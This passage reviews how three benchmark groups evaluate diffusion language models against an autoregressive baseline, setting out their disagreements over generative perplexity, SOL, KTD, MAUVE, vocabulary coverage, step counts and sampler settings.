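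The table shows the models that appear in at least two of the benchmarks. It omits FMLM, a faster version of FLM that took 32 steps in one benchmark and 2 in another. DUO is a diffusion model that corrupts text with random tokens instead of blanks, and SEDD is an older diffusion model. The ELF row combines ELF-M with 64 steps, the smaller ELF-B with 128 steps, and a version with 1,024 steps.

| Model | Generative perplexity: Franca and Tong | Kornhardt and colleagues | Jiang and colleagues | Mean rank | SOL | KTD |
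|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | 35.3 | 34.9 | 35.4 | 2.58 | 22.2 | 0.017 |
| RePlaid | 70.6 | – | 22.5 | 2.83 | – | 0.026 |
| LangFlow | 37.0 | 36.9 | 36.2 | 5.17 | 30.5 | 0.027 |
| DUO | 90.8 | 76.9 | 77.2 | 6.00 | 32.6 | 0.056 |
| MDLM | 110.5 | 59.4 | 42.3 | 5.08 | 36.4 | 0.073 |
| SEDD | 110.0 | – | 41.0 | 5.33 | – | 0.076 |
| ELF | 22.0 | 21.9 | 7.3 | 5.67 | 32.9 | 0.088 |
| FLM | 62.8 | 63.1 | 61.6 | 10.17 | 48.4 | 0.173 |

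Leaving ELF aside, five models appear in all three benchmarks. SOL and KTD rank them in the same order: the autoregressive model, LangFlow, DUO, MDLM and FLM. Franca and Tong also rank the autoregressive model first and FLM last, but they place MDLM second, just ahead of LangFlow.

One possible reason is that the three groups tested different kinds of text from MDLM. In the perplexity columns, their figures for LangFlow, FLM and the autoregressive model are within 3% of each other, so the text they tested from those models was probably similar. For MDLM the figures are 110.5, 59.4 and 42.3, and the average within-text entropy falls from 5.64 to 5.45 to 5.28 nats. Numerical precision is a likely cause. MDLM's published sampler draws tokens with 32-bit numbers, and rounding then acts like a lower temperature, because the extreme random values needed to pick very unlikely tokens never come up.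 The RePlaid rows also describe different models, since Franca and Tong received their texts from RePlaid's developers, while Jiang and colleagues trained their own copy with a different tokenizer.

The mean rank has its own weakness, because it ignores how large the differences between models are. On the Fréchet distance, the best six models score between 368.8 and 372.2, less than 1% apart. DUO comes second of the sixteen on this measure, and this counts as much in the mean rank as it would if the gaps were large. It comes fifth on the energy distance and eighth on MAUVE. Four models lead at least one of the six measures, so the order near the top depends largely on which measures are included.

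### CoBit-M: predictable and repetitive

CoBit-M has the lowest generative perplexity of the twelve trained models, 19.3, but the worst mean rank, 12.00. Its outputs share far too many phrases with each other. Their Self-BLEU, which measures this overlap, is 0.545, compared with 0.050 for real text and at most 0.137 for the other trained models. CoBit-M also has a worse Fréchet distance than two of the samplers that string together common words or phrases.

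Judges that read one or two texts at a time can't detect this. Nemotron, the best of the language-model judges, rated CoBit-M third among the trained models, just above the autoregressive one. Across the twelve models, Nemotron's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.90 with generative perplexity, so adding such a judge to generative perplexity provides little new evidence when the models all produce fluent text.

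### Two very different results for ELF

In Jiang and colleagues' benchmark, ELF has a generative perplexity of 7.30, half that of real text. Its MAUVE score is 0.006, close to the 0.004 scored by one text copied 1,024 times. However, ELF-M scored 0.862 in Franca and Tong's benchmark.

Within-text entropy was 4.74 nats in the first case and 5.20 in the second, against about 5.45 for real text, so each text from the low-scoring version is much more repetitive. However, that version has not collapsed onto a few outputs, since its word frequencies vary slightly more from text to text than those of real texts. It also does much better than FLM on KTD, although FLM's MAUVE score is much higher, at 0.253.

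MAUVE may exaggerate the problem because it normally uses only the last token's hidden state. Kornhardt and colleagues found that 54% of the texts from ELF-L, the largest version, ended with a full stop, but only 3% did after they cut off the last eight tokens. Franca and Tong computed their features from only the first 512 tokens, so the endings of their 1,024-token texts had no effect.

Formatting could matter too. ELF's developers trained it on a differently tokenized copy of OpenWebText, so Kornhardt and colleagues compare it with a separate reference sample. But Franca and Tong used the ordinary reference and still got 0.862, so formatting alone can't explain the gap. The remaining possible causes are the model version, the number of steps and the other sampler settings, and no experiment has separated them.

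### A diffusion model ahead of the autoregressive baseline

One diffusion model, Soft-Masked, beat the autoregressive baseline on SOL, with 18.97 against 22.21. Soft-Masked mixes its top three predictions from the previous step into the blanks that other masked models leave plain. The version that beat the baseline also used ReMDM, a sampler that blanks some filled positions again so that the model can correct them. It beat the baseline with all three encoders that Kornhardt and colleagues tried. Another diffusion model, LDDM-U, beat the baseline with two encoders but lost to it with the third, Dream.

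The comparison isn't quite even, because Soft-Masked used top-p sampling with p = 0.9 while the autoregressive model used pure sampling. Top-p sampling might have helped the autoregressive model too. In a separate test with GPT-2 XL, it improved SOL when the model continued real openings but worsened it when the model generated text without a prompt. Soft-Masked and the autoregressive model are both still far from the data, since the SOL between two samples of real text is only 2.07.

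Kornhardt and colleagues checked whether ReMDM improved coverage or only quality. They compared it with the ordinary sampler on the same Soft-Masked network, using nearest-neighbour measures with k = 4 and 5,000 texts on each side:

| Measure | Ordinary sampler | ReMDM |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 77.5% | 80.0% |
| Recall | 62.6% | 69.3% |
| Coverage | 74.1% | 76.1% |

All three measures rose in each of three repetitions, but the gain in coverage was small and shrank to 0.25 percentage points with k = 10. A perfect model would have a coverage of about 94% with k = 4, and both samplers fall far below that. ReMDM also needed about 47% more runs of the network.

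### More steps

Franca and Tong found that giving a diffusion model more steps can move its output away from the data, although in theory more steps should make it follow its learned distribution more closely. As they gave CoBit-M and ELF-B more steps, generative perplexity improved but the energy distance to real text grew. CoBit-M's outputs became more similar to one another, and ELF-B repeated more words within each text.

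This isn't a general rule. Kornhardt and colleagues found that more steps usually improved SOL, but by much less than generative perplexity suggested:

| Model | Steps | Generative perplexity | Within-text entropy (nats) | SOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangFlow | 128 | 59.0 | 5.43 | 32.5 |
| LangFlow | 1,024 | 36.9 | 5.26 | 30.5 |
| ELF-B | 128 | 45.4 | 5.31 | 33.7 |
| ELF-B | 1,024 | 24.0 | 5.09 | 33.3 |

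ELF-B's perplexity nearly halved, while its distance from the data fell by only 1%. The two groups disagree about the direction of ELF-B's change, but they measured different things, since the figures above come from a deterministic sampler and SOL compares hidden states rather than entities and discourse. Nobody has yet computed both distances on the same texts.

The final step can matter as much as the number of steps. A faster version of DUO can finish by drawing the remaining tokens at random or by always taking the most probable ones. Taking the most probable tokens improved generative perplexity from 62.3 to 46.5 but worsened SOL from 30.6 to 31.8. MAUVE fell from 0.836 to 0.492, partly because the last tokens of the texts were less varied. When Kornhardt and colleagues reweighted the texts so that their last tokens were as varied as in real text, MAUVE rose to 0.591.

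### Vocabulary coverage

Jiang and colleagues compared 1,024 real texts with 1,024 texts generated by each model. The autoregressive model's texts contained 54.25% of the distinct words in the real texts, DUO's 51.33%, LangFlow's 44.24% and ELF's 19.66%.

Even a perfect sampler would stay far below 100%, because many words are so rare that a sample contains them only by luck. If 1,000 words each have a one in ten chance of appearing in a sample of this size, the real sample will contain about 100 of them, and a second real sample will contain only about 10 of those 100.

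The published counts allow a rough estimate of a perfect sampler's score. The 1,024 real texts contain 44,019 different words, and the full collection of 110,473 texts contains 713,028. If each doubling of the number of texts adds the same percentage of new words, that percentage is about 51%, and a second real sample would share only about 49% of its words with the first. The growth rate probably isn't constant, so this figure could be off by several points. Even so, ELF's score is clear evidence that it lacks words, while the scores of the autoregressive model and DUO are not evidence that they do.

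Coverage of the full collection's vocabulary has a better baseline. The real sample covers 6.17% of it, the autoregressive model 5.69%, DUO 4.95%, LangFlow 3.80% and ELF 1.55%. The real sample has a slight advantage because it is part of the collection, which therefore contains all of its words. At the same growth rate, about 9% of the words in new real texts would be missing from the collection, which lowers the realistic target to about 5.6%. The autoregressive model reaches this target, DUO falls about an eighth short, and ELF reaches little more than a quarter of it.

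These counts can also rank models differently from the usual pair of scores. One version of RePlaid had a much better generative perplexity than LangFlow (17.1 against 36.2) and a similar within-text entropy, but it used fewer different words in the same amount of text (37,384 against 41,763).

### How to report results

All three teams consider generative perplexity and within-text entropy insufficient evidence and want comparisons with real text. They differ on how many measures to report. Kornhardt and colleagues propose SOL as a single main score. Franca and Tong recommend four distances built on different representations, plus a language-model judge and two entropy measures. Jiang and colleagues report KTD alongside duplicate rates, repetition within texts, invalid outputs and counts of groups named in advance, and they advise against using these to declare an overall winner. Their approach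 is the most useful for mode coverage, because an average can hide a missing group.

The groups also use different controls. Jiang and colleagues score a second real sample of the same size, which got 0.962 on MAUVE and very close to zero on KTD. Kornhardt and colleagues do the same for SOL. Franca and Tong list real text at a perfect 1.000 on MAUVE, which an independent sample would not normally reach. Their control is a set of training-free samplers, which a new measure should rank below every trained model. Two of their six measures, the Fréchet distance and the substring kernel, fail this test.

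Sample size must also stay fixed. When Franca and Tong raised the number of texts from 128 to 1,024, every model's MAUVE score fell, and DUO dropped from fourth to eighth place. The error margins Kornhardt and colleagues report for SOL reflect only variation from the random projections, so they don't show how much SOL depends on the sample.

The sharpest disagreement is about sampler settings. Franca and Tong keep the developers' defaults, and recommend reporting results for several step counts and stating the numerical precision. Jiang and colleagues separate faithful reproductions of published models from comparisons under the same conditions. They also ask for running time and memory use, because a step can take longer or use more memory in one model than in another.

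Kornhardt and colleagues test several settings per model. For some versions of ELF, they considered only settings whose entropy was close to that of real text and chose the ones with the lowest generative perplexity, so the choice relied on the two scores they criticise. The published sampler of BD3-LM, another diffusion model, discards a text and starts again if its recent words become too repetitive. They kept this rule, so BD3-LM's score reflects both the model and the filter.

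Pynadath and colleagues propose comparing models by their curves of perplexity against entropy over many temperatures, rather than at single settings. In their comparison, DUO did best at the entropy of real text, while CANDI did best at a perplexity of about 17. A distance from real data may make such curves less necessary. When Kornhardt and colleagues varied the temperature of three diffusion models in steps of 0.1, SOL was best at a temperature of 1 for all three.
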